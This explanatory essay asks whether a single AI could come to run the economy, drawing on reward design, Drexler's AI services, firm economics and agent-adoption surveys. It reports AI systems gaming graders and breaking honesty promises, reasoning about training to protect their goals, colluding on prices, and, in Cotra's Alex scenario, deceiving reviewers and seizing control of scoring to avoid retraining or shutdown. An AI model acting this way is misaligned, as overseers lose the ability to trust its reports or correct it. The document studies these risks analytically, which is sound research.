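In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no method of combining people's preferences avoids every difficulty. Suppose a planner can improve hospitals, cut taxes or clean the air, and three citizens rank these plans from best to worst:

- Ana: hospitals, taxes, air
- Ben: taxes, air, hospitals
- Chloe: air, hospitals, taxes

Two of the three voters prefer hospitals to tax cuts, two prefer tax cuts to clean air, and two prefer clean air to hospitals. Each option loses a majority vote to one of the others, so majority voting gives the planner no best plan.

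Arrow proved that when there are at least three options, no rule for combining people's rankings can meet all four conditions he suggested for a fair rule. The rule should produce a consistent ranking whatever people's preferences are. It should put one option above another if everybody does. Its ranking of any two options should depend only on how people rank those two, and it shouldn't just copy one person's ranking.

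A reward puts all outcomes in a single order, so designers who build it from people's rankings alone must break at least one of the conditions in Arrow's theorem. The theorem doesn't make all rewards equally bad or rule out a sensible one. Designers can avoid its limits by adding up well-being scores, which record how strongly people feel, but then they must decide whether a 7 from Ana means the same as a 7 from Ben. *The AI Economist* avoided this problem by defining each simulated worker's welfare with a formula.

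Arrow's theorem applies to governments too, so it isn't an objection specific to AI. But an elected government has to ask people again every few years, whereas a fixed reward would commit the system to one way of resolving their disagreements.

### Societies that pursue what they can measure

People can change a reward if they notice a flaw in it. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who helped develop RL from human feedback, thinks such corrections will work only for a while. *What Failure Looks Like* (2019) starts from the fact that trial and error works best on goals that people can measure quickly. It is easier to persuade a voter than to help the voter find out what is true, and easier to reduce reported crime than to prevent crime. AI would widen the gap between goals that are easy to measure and goals that are not, because it can try far more strategies than people can.

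In Christiano's account, companies, police forces and legislatures adopt these tools and get good results at first. Eventually companies earn much of their profit by manipulating customers and capturing regulators, while police forces reduce complaints by hiding their failures. People respond by improving the measures and banning particular abuses. But the system becomes too complicated for them to follow, so they hand the job of correcting it to more AI, which also has to learn from something measurable.

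The same thing could happen if a thousand companies each used a separate AI, so Christiano's argument doesn't show that many systems would be safer than one. The argument is also a forecast, and it holds only if AI finds ways around people's measures faster than people improve them. But a single planner might also run the statistical office, which would leave people with fewer independent figures to compare with its reward.

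### Whether a system pursues its reward

The examples above assume that a planner trained on a number will try to raise that number. The AI researcher Alex Turner disputes this in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (2024), where "x-risk" is short for existential risk. He argues that reward is a tool for controlling how strongly training changes a network's weights. In the umbrella shop's update rule, for example, profit appears only as a multiplier, G − b, which determines how far the weights move. The finished program has learned to charge $10, but it may contain nothing that represents profit. If the owner began scoring it on the number of umbrellas sold, it would keep charging $10 until further training changed its weights.

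Bostrom had written that reinforcement learning (RL) typically creates systems that seek to maximise a reward signal, and that a clever enough system would therefore tend to seize control of the signal. In reply, Turner called this nonsense and wrote that nobody had ever trained an artificial system that intentionally sought to maximise its reward. But Turner's essay does not cover systems that people deliberately train to be autonomous. When a reader asked about very long RL on the results of actions in rich environments, Turner agreed that it could be a very bad idea. That description closely fits an AI trained end to end by RL to run the economy. Turner also worries about competitive pressure to automate economic decisions.

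One critic replied that Bostrom had in mind a system that keeps learning while it acts and pursues distant consequences. The critic accepted that training may produce a network that falls short of the highest possible reward, but did not find this reassuring, because a network that fails to pursue a bad reward has no particular reason to pursue what people wanted instead. Likewise, a rocket that misses the Moon because of faulty navigation is not therefore likely to land on Mars. Another participant thought that a bad reward and a failure to pursue it might sometimes cancel out. An AI might refuse to tamper with its reward, much as people who know that cocaine is pleasant may avoid it because they don't want to become addicts.

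Another objection was that programs that search seem to pursue reward. AlphaZero, a successor to the Go program described earlier, uses its network to estimate how good a position is and then examines many possible continuations. The more it examines, the less the network's errors matter, and the closer its choice comes to the one with the highest reward. Go programs of this kind gave up territory when they were ahead, because they were rewarded for winning, whatever the margin. Turner answered that such a program might be pursuing victory, which had coincided with reward in training, rather than reward itself.

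Whether an economic planner searches or acts from habit matters more than its ultimate goal. A planner that compares thousands of plans by their predicted effect on GDP could discover the two-year price trick even if nobody had tried it, while a network that acts only on habits would be much less likely to use the trick unless it had found it in training.

Byrnes expects an AI that can run companies for years or found new sciences to choose actions for their consequences, as RL agents and planning programs do. The only other source of such competence that Byrnes thinks works in practice is imitating people. Byrnes argues that systems that choose actions for their consequences are ruthless by default, because their designers built them to find whatever raises the objective. If such an AI is penalized for lying, for example, it learns to avoid getting caught. Byrnes has no objection to ruthless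 programs that play chess or design chips, and would in principle accept one ruling the universe if somebody first defined a good future without leaving any loopholes.

Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 2* points out that programmers write RL rewards in code, which leaves no room for common sense. One program avoided losing at Tetris by pausing the game forever. Byrnes thinks today's language models are less prone to this because they get most of their abilities from imitating human text, though more RL may erode that advantage. A reader of the later essay objected that a model built on imitation might keep human-like goals even as RL made it more capable. Nobody knows how much of what a model learns from imitation would survive RL on the scale needed to train it to run the world economy.

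### The 2026 experiments on reward-seeking

Ordinary tests cannot show whether a model is serving its users or pursuing a high score from the grader, the automated process that scores its work. The model behaves the same way in both cases as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) presents a way to tell the two apart.

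They trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy learned that graders prefer double quotation marks in computer code while users prefer single ones. The other learned the opposite. In the programming language Python, the choice makes no difference to what a program does. Both copies then wrote code, and the researchers compared them:

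gap = D(graders want double, users want single) − D(graders want single, users want double)

Here D is the share of answers in which most quotation marks are double. A positive gap means the model's answers follow the grader's preference. The documents had to describe graders and users as wanting opposite things, because a model given documents only about graders might treat users as having the same preference. As a check, the researchers deliberately trained models to please graders, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please.

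They then tested versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a single RL run that included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions tended to side more with graders, while their choices in comparisons that didn't involve graders changed relatively little.

In a test of honesty instead of style, the model had to choose between completing its task and keeping a promise to a supervisor that it would be honest. An early version broke the promise 40% of the time after learning that graders reward completed tasks, and 24% after learning that they reward honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. Training on cheating had a similar effect on another model, gpt-oss-120b, whose average shift towards what the grader rewards rose from 33 to 86 percentage points.

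The late version's honesty depended heavily on what it believed about the grader, which is strong evidence that RL can do more than strengthen habits. The result doesn't establish the model's ultimate goal, because Højmark and colleagues count a model as reward-seeking whether it pursues approval for its own sake or to protect some other goal. They tested only coding tasks and could not rule out that some feature of the documents favoured one authority.

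They also review signs of the same behaviour in other companies' models. In about 5% of the RL episodes that Anthropic sampled for Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor of the model's internal activity found signs that the model was aware of a grader, although neither the prompt nor the model's written output mentioned grading.

RL does not always have this effect. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried to replicate the study on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RL on automatically checkable tasks, and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 and o3 differ in too many ways for this result to show why o3 became more reward-seeking.

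Varied training may be part of the explanation. Suppose training consists of 10,000 updates. If they all come from one task, a trick that works only on that task has as many chances to grow stronger as a general habit of working out what the grader rewards. If they come equally from 100 tasks, each trick gets only 100 chances, but the general habit still gets 10,000. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy mathematical model, in which enough variety lets reward-seeking become dominant even when it is very rare at the start. An economy would provide extremely varied training, so if the toy model holds at that scale, a planner would be especially likely to learn to pursue its score.

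Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, offers a more general framework, trait selection decomposition. It quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL, so that researchers can test explanations previously stated only in words. The team checked it on several RL set-ups and models. Such measurements could help show whether varied training favours reward-seeking.

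### Hard to build or dangerous once built

People cite the difficulty of choosing a reward as evidence both that nobody will build a competent planner this way and that such a planner would be dangerous. A bad reward prevents competence only if it teaches the system little about running an economy. A planner that could get 54% growth by switching prices back and forth, for example, might never learn how to build a port. But a bad reward is most dangerous when the system learns a great deal, because it can then build ports and power stations and use them for purposes nobody chose.

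Premise 4, that nobody can specify a reward that captures what people want, is a better reason not to build such a planner than to expect that nobody will. Profit is a flawed measure of what people want, yet companies that pursue it still become very good at making products such as umbrellas. A planner trained on a flawed reward could probably become competent too, if it had enough trials to learn from. Its makers might not notice the flaw, since they would probably judge their success by the same reward.

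If an already trained network were put in charge of the economy, nobody would need to write a reward for running it. But the network would keep the tendencies its earlier training had instilled, and o3 became more reward-seeking during training that had nothing to do with running an economy. Nobody could be sure how a network that had learned to look for a grader would behave in a job without one.

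### Instructions and human review

Some people would reply that the reward doesn't have to be fixed in advance. Users already give language models instructions in ordinary language, look at the results and correct them. A government could tell a planner to raise living standards, and a good language model would not treat deporting unhappy people as a way to do that. Silver and Sutton propose something close to this, a reward that users help to shape.

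Training can also encourage good behaviour more generally. OpenAI researchers used RL to reward traits such as truthfulness and willingness to accept correction in realistic scenarios, and their models improved on several broader safety tests. *Beneficial Trait RL* (Samyani and Jozdien, 2026) reproduced the main results on one open model, including improvements in fields outside its training. Results on other models were much weaker, perhaps because the training data was not good enough or because newer models had less room to improve.

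*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) uses a model from evolutionary theory to study an agent that must choose between two objectives. The agent runs as a family of copies, which all follow the same rule but may act differently by chance. On each occasion people reward the same action for every copy, so the copies that took it multiply and the others disappear. Suppose people reward finishing a task on a share p of occasions, and on the rest they reward a competing aim, such as stopping to ask permission. A family whose copies always finish dies out the first time people reward asking. Apart from a constant, a family whose copies finish with probability f grows in the long run at the rate

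p log f + (1 − p) log(1 − f)

which is highest when f = p. If people reward finishing 80% of the time, the most successful family finishes 80% of the time and asks permission the other 20%. An automatic checker that always rewards finishing makes p equal to 1, so the copies that survive never ask.

Ordinary RL doesn't offer this protection, because it averages scores over many attempts. If finishing earns a reward on 80% of occasions, a network gets the highest average by always finishing, unless it can tell which occasions those are.

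If developers train the system on human reviewers' verdicts, those verdicts become the reward, and the system can learn to hide its failures from the reviewers. Developers could instead keep the verdicts out of training and use them only to block bad plans. The system would then get less practice at fooling reviewers, but if developers kept retraining it until its plans passed, much of the pressure to deceive would return.

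A system might also behave well under review to avoid changes to its goals. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that a language model occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions might affect later training. The model appeared to be protecting goals that it thought its developers shared, but a model with worse goals could reason the same way.

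Even if the system described its plans honestly, they would be hard to review, because reviewers would have to approve them long before seeing the results. They could immediately reject a plan to deport people, but they might need thirty years to find out that a pension reform had failed.

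## One general system or many specialised ones

Reviewers would find a thirty-year plan easier to check if many separate systems had each done a small part of the work. Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his ideas about nanotechnology, thinks AI could cover the whole economy this way. In the AI services model he set out in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), task-specific systems together do everything a general agent could. He meant the model partly as a forecast and partly as advice, because he thought the most natural path for developers was also one of the safer ones.

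### Services that build other services

In his summary of the report, Rohin Shah defines a service as an AI system that does a particular task within set limits on its time, resources and output. Drexler's main example is translation. A system that translates a chemistry textbook well may need to know a lot of chemistry, but its task ends when it has translated the text. Developers will train it for quality and efficiency, which removes computation that doesn't improve the translation. Drexler therefore expects even a superhuman translator to have no use for long-term plans.

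Services can call on other services. A system that orders stock for the umbrella shop might use a weather forecaster, a demand forecaster and a service that writes to suppliers. If the shop wanted a service that didn't exist yet, such as advice on repairs, other services would build it. One would interpret the request and ask questions, while others would propose designs, test a candidate and monitor how it performed in use. Building AI involves the same kind of work, so services could gradually take over AI research and speed it up. Together, the services could then learn any job, which is what people usually mean by general intelligence, although no single service could do everything.

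Drexler thinks a unified agent would add little, because customers pay for results, such as a finished car journey or a proved theorem, and specialised services would already supply them. Separate services are also easier to check. Developers can test a vision system by itself, compare rival designs, and use one system to look for faults in another's work. If one agent did both the designing and the checking, the check would not be independent.

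In his report, Drexler also asks what inputs, outputs and objective could train a single system end to end by RL to converse, drive and do AI research, all well. A driving system that learns only on roads will seldom encounter a child chasing a ball, though this is common in playgrounds. Drexler would train a separate model of human behaviour on many kinds of scene and have the driving system use it. He thinks RL is a good way to train such components but an implausible way to produce the whole system. This is a further difficulty for the trained-for-it claim, because even a planner with plenty of trials would learn very indirectly about children chasing balls if its reward were national income.

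A collection of services also isn't necessarily a single agent. Each service may have consistent preferences even if the collection doesn't, just as majority voting left Ana, Ben and Chloe without a consistent ranking. Drexler still doesn't consider the collection safe by default, and warns that services might develop agent-like behaviour through their interactions and that people may deliberately build agents with open-ended goals such as making money. He also expects somebody to build a general agent eventually unless others actively prevent it.

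### Whether tasks come apart

In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services* (2019), the AI researcher Richard Ngo agreed that services would probably replace people in most demanding jobs well before anyone built a single superhuman system, but he doubted that the services would stay ahead for long. He thought it would be hard to make powerful services safe individually, and hard to combine weak ones into anything that could compete with a unified agent.

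Ngo's example was the essay he was writing. He had formed an overall impression of Drexler's ideas from conversations and reading, and he kept revising it as he wrote. He couldn't see how one service would understand the ideas and then pass that understanding to another that did the writing. He accepted that a good system might well have parts, but he expected that requiring people to specify those parts, or even to understand them, would be uncompetitive, because networks that found their own internal structure had usually done better. Shah drew the same lesson from computer vision and language processing, where end-to-end systems had replaced systems that engineers built in stages. The lesson has exceptions, such as Glasmachers's stacked modules, which end-to-end training could barely teach.

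People also use much the same abilities in most of the jobs they do. If a thousand services all need to read, reason and understand what a customer wants, it takes fewer resources to develop these abilities once. Ngo added that something has to decide which services to combine for a new task. An overseer that could do this for any task would need to understand the world broadly and carry out plans over long periods. It might therefore be as dangerous as the general agent it was supposed to make unnecessary. Ngo guessed that Drexler would divide the overseer into services too, so the disagreement is again about whether a divided system can compete with a general one.

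Peter McCluskey, one of the report's reviewers whom Hanson quotes in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, roughly estimated that splitting the search for a cancer cure into narrow goals and checking each one might delay the cure by hours or months compared with using a single agent. He had no realistic example in which the delay would clearly push people towards the single agent, but he found this one close enough to be unsettling.

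Steven Byrnes expects somebody to invent an AI design that can learn any job without special engineering for each. He points to the human brain, whose design has barely changed in 100,000 years but has let people work out how to run companies, drive cars and go to the moon. The comparison is good evidence that such a design is possible, but no single brain did all of those things. Millions of people with similar brains learned different trades and depended on one another, so one AI design could learn every job and still leave the economy with many separate workers.

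### Tools and agents

Many of the services in Drexler's report would advise people and leave the action to them. The essayist Gwern Branwen thinks such arrangements are unstable. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that people who use agents will outcompete people who use AI only as a tool, partly because the human step becomes a bottleneck. If people account for a share h of the time a job takes, and AI does the rest s times faster, the whole job becomes

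1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster. Suppose a buyer's approval takes up 10% of the time needed to order stock, and AI makes everything else a hundred times faster. The whole job becomes about nine times faster, and the approval now takes up 92% of the time that remains. Further improvements to the AI hardly help, whereas removing the buyer would make the job more than ten times faster again.

Gwern illustrates the shrinking human share with "advanced chess", in which players use chess programs during a game. At first grandmasters chose most of the moves and relied on the program to catch blunders. Later the programs chose most of the moves, and by about 2007 humans increasingly made the deciding mistakes, sometimes losing because they clicked on the wrong square.

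Agents may also learn better than tools because they can choose which data to study, which experiment to run next and how long to think about a problem. An agent can also decline to act and just answer questions, so in principle it can do whatever a tool can. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He also calls RL "a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but the least bad way to learn to control something complex. This fits current practice, in which developers pretrain a network before applying RL.

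Gwern's argument is a reason to think AI is more likely to act without waiting for people, but it gives little reason to expect one AI rather than many. A thousand companies could each replace an advisory program with a separate purchasing agent, and Drexler includes task-specific agents among the AI services he describes.

### Why firms stop growing

In 1937 the economist Ronald Coase asked why firms exist if markets work well, and why one big firm doesn't produce everything if firms work well. He answered both questions by comparing costs. To buy something on the market, a firm has to find a supplier, negotiate a price and agree a contract. It can avoid those costs by doing the work itself, with managers telling employees what to do. But as a firm grows, its managers have more to keep track of and make more mistakes. The firm stops growing when organising one more task inside it costs as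 much as buying the result outside.

Suppose every purchase costs $30 in searching and haggling. Managing the first task inside the firm costs 50 cents, and each further task costs 50 cents more to manage than the one before. The sixtieth task then costs $30 to manage, and the firm stops there. In general it takes on

n = m / c

tasks, where m is the cost of using the market once and c is the amount by which management costs rise with each task.

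Economists have since studied this choice as "make versus buy". Hanson reports that firms do better to make things that must fit closely with their main decisions or are hard to describe in a contract, and to buy most other things. He thinks Drexler's critics repeat two familiar errors. People have long overestimated how easily one firm could grow to dominate an economy, and novice programmers overestimate how easily they can build a large program with little internal structure. Neural networks have less visible structure than the programs they replaced, but Hanson points out that the best ones still have plenty, and he expects much larger systems to need more.

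This record is good evidence about organisations made up of people. In *AGI will drastically increase economies of scale* (2019), Wei Dai, a computer scientist who writes about AI risk, argues that much of the cost of running a large organisation comes from conflicting interests. Employees hide spare time, and divisions exaggerate their needs. Dai argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI able to do nearly all the mental work that people can, would remove this cost, one of the main limits on organisations, because copies of one AI with the same values could get accurate information by asking one another. In the example, if c fell to a tenth of its old value, the firm would grow from 60 tasks to 600.

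Dai added that a merged company could charge itself efficient prices. Suppose one company makes umbrellas for $4 each, another owns all the shops, and customers buy 20 − p umbrellas a day at a price of p dollars. The maker earns most by charging the shops $12. The shops then charge customers $16 and sell four a day, so the maker earns $32 and the shops earn $16. A merged company would charge customers $12, sell eight a day and earn $64, a third more than the two companies earned in total. Human companies can also gain from merging this way, but a larger company costs more to manage. If copies avoid most of that extra cost, mergers could continue from one industry to the next until a single AI controlled the whole economy.

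Shah found the argument compelling for human-level AI that does what a particular person wants, but he had reservations. In his experience of large companies, people shared the company's aims well enough, but its plan was too complicated for any of them to understand. He later accepted that conflicting interests were probably the larger problem. He also thought the law would stop monopolies from merging, and that a firm without rivals could no longer learn from seeing which companies fail.

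Dai replied that the law might not prevent mergers between monopolies in different industries, and that a company could keep separate accounts for each division and close the ones that lost money. Separate accounts would work well for a large company in a market but would be less informative if one AI owned everything, because the profit of its steel division would depend on a steel price the AI had set itself. Mises raised the same difficulty about state planners. Dai also expected countries that centralised their economies under AI to gain influence over countries that refused. Shah accepted this where war was a threat, but saw no other mechanism that would force a slower-growing country to follow.

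AI could also reduce the cost of using markets. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, an essay written in a personal capacity, Seb Krier of Google DeepMind imagines that everyone has an AI agent to negotiate for them. In one example, a family whose child has asthma has its agent post a fee for diesel trucks that use the street. A delivery truck's agent compares the fee with the cost of a detour and chooses the cheaper one. People wouldn't negotiate over something so small themselves, because the haggling would take more time and effort than the cleaner air was worth to them.

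Krier's argument bears directly on Dai's, although Krier isn't writing about the size of firms. If AI cuts m from $30 to $3 and c from 50 cents to 5 cents, the firm in the example still stops at 60 tasks. AI makes firms larger only if it lowers the cost of managing proportionally more than the cost of trading, and neither Dai nor Krier estimates both. Dai's argument is somewhat stronger here because agents that work for different owners still have reasons to mislead one another, but it loses that advantage if a company's copies don't share the company's aims.

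### What developers built

A month after Drexler published his report, OpenAI presented GPT-2, an early general-purpose large language model (LLM). Drexler returned to his predictions four years later in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 Years*. He had expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but a single model could now translate, summarise, answer medical questions and write code. He thought language models "significantly (but not decisively)" undercut one of his earlier arguments, that a general agent would be far more complicated to build than a set of services.

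Cost explains much of the change. If training a network from scratch for one job costs $100 million, doing so for a thousand jobs costs $100 billion. If a general model costs $10 billion and adapting it to each job costs $1 million, the same thousand jobs cost $11 billion. Sharing the cost also makes automation more sudden, because once the general model is trained, each new job adds only $1 million.

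In a comment on Shah's summary, Dai asked why somebody wouldn't assemble services into a general agent as soon as they could. Drexler's report had relied on the claim that such an agent would need conceptual breakthroughs that services did not. Shah suggested this was because existing methods trained systems only over limited periods, and nobody knew how to make them plan over very long ones. Language models have weakened this defence, because a developer can turn one into an agent by giving it tools and letting it repeatedly choose its next step. Drexler conceded in his update that general agents might be easier to build than he had thought.

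Drexler was more successful at predicting how people would use the models. Companies fit a general model to a particular role through further training or written instructions, a pattern he summed up as "Generality facilitates specialization." He still sees no persuasive argument that a single powerful agent would be more valuable than a group of task-focused ones. His later restatement, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, describes intelligence as "a resource, not an entity".

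Running costs also push companies towards specialised systems. Krier argues that a very general model is an expensive way to do a narrow task, so developers will compress general models into smaller ones for particular uses. Suppose a large model costs two cents per request, and a small one that imitates it on a single task costs a tenth of a cent. If the small model costs $1 million to make, it pays for itself after about 53 million requests. A popular translation service would soon reach that number, but a service that values antique umbrellas never would. Companies will therefore probably keep using general models for rare tasks and switch to smaller ones for many common tasks.

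Specialisation can also happen inside a network. Drexler's 2019 report mentions "mixture of experts" networks, which contain many sub-networks and use only a few for each input. This can increase a network's capacity by a factor of 100 to 1,000 with little extra computation. But training determines what each sub-network does, and this may not match any task that people would recognise. A company could not take out the part that handles contracts and test it separately, as Drexler would like.

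Simple task-specific programs are also still useful. In the AutoVend test, fixed stock-control rules did better than four of the five language models. A shop could use a language model to deal with suppliers and customers, and use the rules to decide how much to order. In the terms of Drexler's report, this would be one service employing another.

### Minds that merge and minds that trade

Krier argues that imagining AGI as a "single omniscient brain-God" repeats the central planner's mistake. He expects a mixture of agents, applications and robots, many of them derived from a few general models. He takes the term "virtual agent economy" from a 2025 paper by Nenad Tomašev of Google DeepMind and colleagues, who use it for a layer of the economy in which AI agents deal with one another too fast for people to oversee directly. In this view, AI gets much of its ability from a network of agents,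 just as people get much of theirs from societies and markets.

A forum essay, *Your Left Brain Doesn't Trade With Your Right*, disputes a shorter version of this view that Krier posted on social media. It argues that trade, contracts and prices are ways of coping with human limits. A lawyer can't copy a chemist's knowledge, so the two have to cooperate, but an AI that has learned chemistry could instantly share the relevant weights with another AI. The essay predicts that separate AIs will combine into one universal intelligence, whose parts would no more need to trade than the two halves of a brain do. As evidence, it says that specialised medical or legal systems may beat general models for a few months, until the next general model overtakes them.

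Several commenters objected that copies of one model still need different information to do different jobs. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, and if copies instead learn by changing their weights, they may diverge until one can no longer use what another has learned. The essay's author replied that most people become competent at a new job within three years, so job-specific knowledge is probably small, and a single network could hold the knowledge for many jobs and switch between them. This is a reasonable answer about skill, but it doesn't address confidential information. A copy that works for one umbrella maker may know its costs and plans, and the maker will not let it share them with a competitor's copy.

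The essay also dismisses prices too quickly. The workshop that made umbrellas and raincoats had a single manager and traded none of its cloth, yet each metre of cloth still had a shadow price of $4 under the best plan. A unified mind with limited steel would likewise need to know what a tonne of it was worth in each use. It wouldn't have to haggle over that value, but much of the information needed to find it would still come from human customers.

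The essay gives better evidence for general models than for a single one. It says that models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI and Anthropic are the best available at nearly everything AI does, and that each company quickly adopts the others' innovations. If companies can catch up with one another so easily, four general models may keep competing for a long time.

The cost of training could still reduce the number of independent networks. Suppose a new generation of models costs each company $10 billion to train, and customers together pay $50 billion more than the models cost to run. Up to five companies of equal size can then cover their costs. If training rises to $30 billion and the surplus over running costs stays the same, only one can. The number of networks therefore depends partly on whether that surplus grows as fast as training costs. A price war would reduce the number, and governments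 or rich companies could increase it by paying for models that lose money.

### When copies act as one agent

Even if only one company survived, its network would run as many copies. *AGIs as collectives*, another forum essay, argues that developers who trained a single AGI would have strong reasons to copy it, and that if the copies cooperated, it might be useful to think of the group as one AGI. The essay compares this to how humans must have looked to chimpanzees. Humans were able to take over the world because millions of them learned from one another, though no individual was clever enough to do it alone. Humans also fought and competed with one another the whole time, which shows that a group can become dominant without being a single agent.

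Copies of a network may behave alike because they make the same errors, have the same aims, or deliberately coordinate. Any of these could be dangerous, but evidence for one doesn't establish the others.

Sharing errors is the weakest way in which copies can resemble a single agent. For example, Anthropic suspected that its AI chief executive and AI shopkeeper shared blind spots. Adding more copies may not help much with such errors. Suppose no copy notices the fault in 8% of faulty contracts, and each copy independently misses 2% of the rest. One copy lets through about 9.8% of the faulty contracts. A second copy reduces this to about 8.04%, and a hundred more can't bring it below 8%. A different model with other blind spots would help much more. If copies worked in every bank and all misjudged the same kind of loan, the banks could fail together even though nobody had planned it.

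Højmark and colleagues' experiments on o3 are closer to a test of shared aims. Copies of the late version mostly broke their promise of honesty if they had learned that graders reward completed tasks, and mostly kept it if they had learned that graders reward honesty. The researchers' explanation is that both sets of copies were trying to please the grader, though their behaviour alone might suggest that they wanted opposite things. Rival companies could similarly get very different behaviour from nearly identical networks without removing their shared aim. But a million copies that each want a high score from their own graders need not want the same outcome, just as a million people who each want to be rich don't form a single agent.

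AI systems can coordinate without sharing weights. In the competitive vending test, the machine operators in Claude's cartel fixed prices together while at least one of them cheated the others, so they were not acting as one agent.

Copies of the same AI may find it easier to cooperate than other rivals do, even without communicating. Suppose two competing umbrella shops each let a copy of the same network set their prices. If both charge $12, each shop earns $50 a day, and if both charge $8, each earns $40. If only one charges $8, it earns $70 and the other earns $15. Each shop therefore earns more by charging $8, whatever the other does. But if each copy knows that the other is a copy and expects it to reason the same way, it may assume that both will choose the same price, and so charge $12. Customers then pay what a cartel would charge, although there is no agreement for a regulator to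 discover. The effect would be weaker if the copies had different instructions and information, because each would be less sure what the other would do.

Drexler thinks that developers can prevent collusion by giving systems different knowledge and roles, having some compete to find faults in others' proposals, and keeping no memory of earlier dealings between them. In his update, he points out that language models suit this well, because training and instructions can make them differ and long-term memory is optional. But businesses may not want to give up the memory, since an agent that forgets its suppliers is less useful. Different roles may not be enough on their own either, since the chief executive and the shopkeeper already had them.

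A cartel among copies of a model is weak evidence that they act as a single agent, because every member's owner profits from it. Stronger evidence would be a copy that sacrificed its own employer's profits to help copies at other firms, for nothing in return. Researchers could test for this by having copies run competing businesses, giving one a chance to help another at its owner's expense, and checking whether it helps less when the competitor is another developer's model.

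## How one network could be given control without being trained for it

A network could end up making most of the world's economic decisions without any training in how to run an economy, and without anyone having planned to give it the job. People who worry about this usually describe some version of four steps:

1. A company trains one model on a wide range of tasks.
2. Firms throughout the economy put copies of it to work.
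3. People stop checking its decisions, because there are too many to check or because nobody can judge them.
4. Firms that still check everything lose business to firms that don't.

Developers have already trained models of this kind. The other steps have happened only in part. They could also happen with several competing models, in which case AI would run the economy without a single network being in control.

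### Cotra's story of Alex

In *Without specific countermeasures*, Cotra tells a detailed story about a single network. An imaginary company, Magma, wants a model that can do any research or engineering work a person could do at a computer. The model, Alex, first learns to predict text, video and other data, then to imitate what people do at a computer. It then goes through RL on many tasks, such as solving maths puzzles, writing software and giving business advice. Human reviewers score much of the work, with some help from automatic measures.

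Magma also tries to make Alex safe. When reviewers catch Alex lying or breaking rules, they penalise it and test it on similar cases until it passes every test they can devise. But the reviewers have biases and make mistakes, so Alex sometimes scores higher by telling them what they want to hear. Cotra expects a model this capable to understand how people train it and to learn to look good to them, even when that means deceiving them. Cotra calls this "playing the training game".

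Magma then puts hundreds of thousands or even millions of copies to work on research. The copies work much faster than people, and their discoveries pay for more computers to run more copies. Soon Magma's staff understand events about as well as someone from 1700 would understand a sped-up film of the next three centuries. They can no longer judge individual decisions, such as how many widgets a factory in Tulsa should make this quarter, so they score the copies on whether profits are rising and people seem better off.

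At that point, Cotra argues, the copies could earn more reward by seizing control of the scoring than by continuing to please people. Copies with other goals would also have a reason to seize control, since people could otherwise retrain them or shut them down. Magma might catch an early attempt and penalise it, but the penalty could teach the copies to wait until they were likely to succeed.

In this last period, Alex's training starts to resemble training to run the economy, because its reward depends on profits and apparent welfare. But by then it already has its skills and much of its power.

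Cotra reaches this outcome by assuming that companies race to build the most powerful models they can, that human feedback on varied tasks is enough to produce a model that can do advanced research by itself, and that companies take only the most obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra finds the assumption about training plausible and adopts the other two as a starting point for discussion, not as forecasts.

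The story also leaves out complications that Cotra expected. Magma trains Alex from scratch in one enormous run and keeps it in the laboratory until its release, into a world that earlier AI has barely changed. All the copies start as the same general scientist and specialise later. Cotra considered this exact version very unlikely, but thought the argument would largely carry over to more realistic cases. Cotra expected more division of labour among different models, and expected companies to keep training them through years of use.

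So far, companies have released one model after another and learned from how people used each, which is closer to Cotra's expectation than to the story. The experiments on o3 support the claim that RL can teach a model to please its grader, but they don't show that such a model would try to seize control of the grading. The story also relies on a single network, because copies of one model might share a goal. If several companies' models did the research, they would have to cooperate to take over, or one would have to get far ahead of the rest.

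### How much companies have handed over

From December 2025 to May 2026, between 17% and 20% of American businesses used AI, according to the U.S. Census Bureau's *Large Firms With at Least 20 Employees Biggest AI Users* (2026). Large firms are more likely to use it. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) found that the 18% of firms using AI in at least one business function accounted for 32% of employment.

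Those figures cover all kinds of AI, and agents that can act are a smaller part. *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026) presents a McKinsey survey in which 40% of respondents from organisations with revenues above $1 billion said they were scaling up AI agents, up from 27% the year before. The share among smaller organisations stayed at 22%.

Some of these agents make important decisions. EconoTimes' *EY Survey Links Connected AI Controls With Reported Savings* (2026) describes a survey of 1,754 senior leaders in business and government by EY and Oxford Economics. In it, 41% said their organisations let agents make or approve material business decisions, but only 6% said they could monitor most or all of their agents, detect problems and recover from them. Pogorelec (2026), in *87% say their AI controls need to work better*, describes a survey of 3,600 decision-makers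 in which more than half said their AI could act on its own and 87% saw weaknesses in how their organisations approved and controlled it.

Firms in other surveys were much more cautious. In PYMNTS's *Companies Trust AI's Advice but Not Its Actions* (2026), all the wholesale firms, 90% of the retailers and 85% of the construction firms let agents look things up but not take actions. *Workplace AI agent use rises, but oversight stays key* (Salivio, 2026) reports that technology workers were using agents much more than a year earlier, but that most of their organisations still limited what the agents could do alone.

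Companies have also withdrawn permission, or at least dropped plans to give it. Plumb (2026) reports in *Share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes falls* that in July 2026, 75% of respondents whose organisations used autonomous agents said they let AI make some changes to live software after automatic tests alone, or planned to within a year. By August, the share had fallen to 56%. A fall that large in one month may partly reflect a change in who answered.

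These results are hard to combine, because "acting on its own" could mean anything from sending a reminder to approving a loan. But they show that many organisations will let AI make important decisions before they can monitor it well. The results don't cover how many of those decisions depend on the same model.

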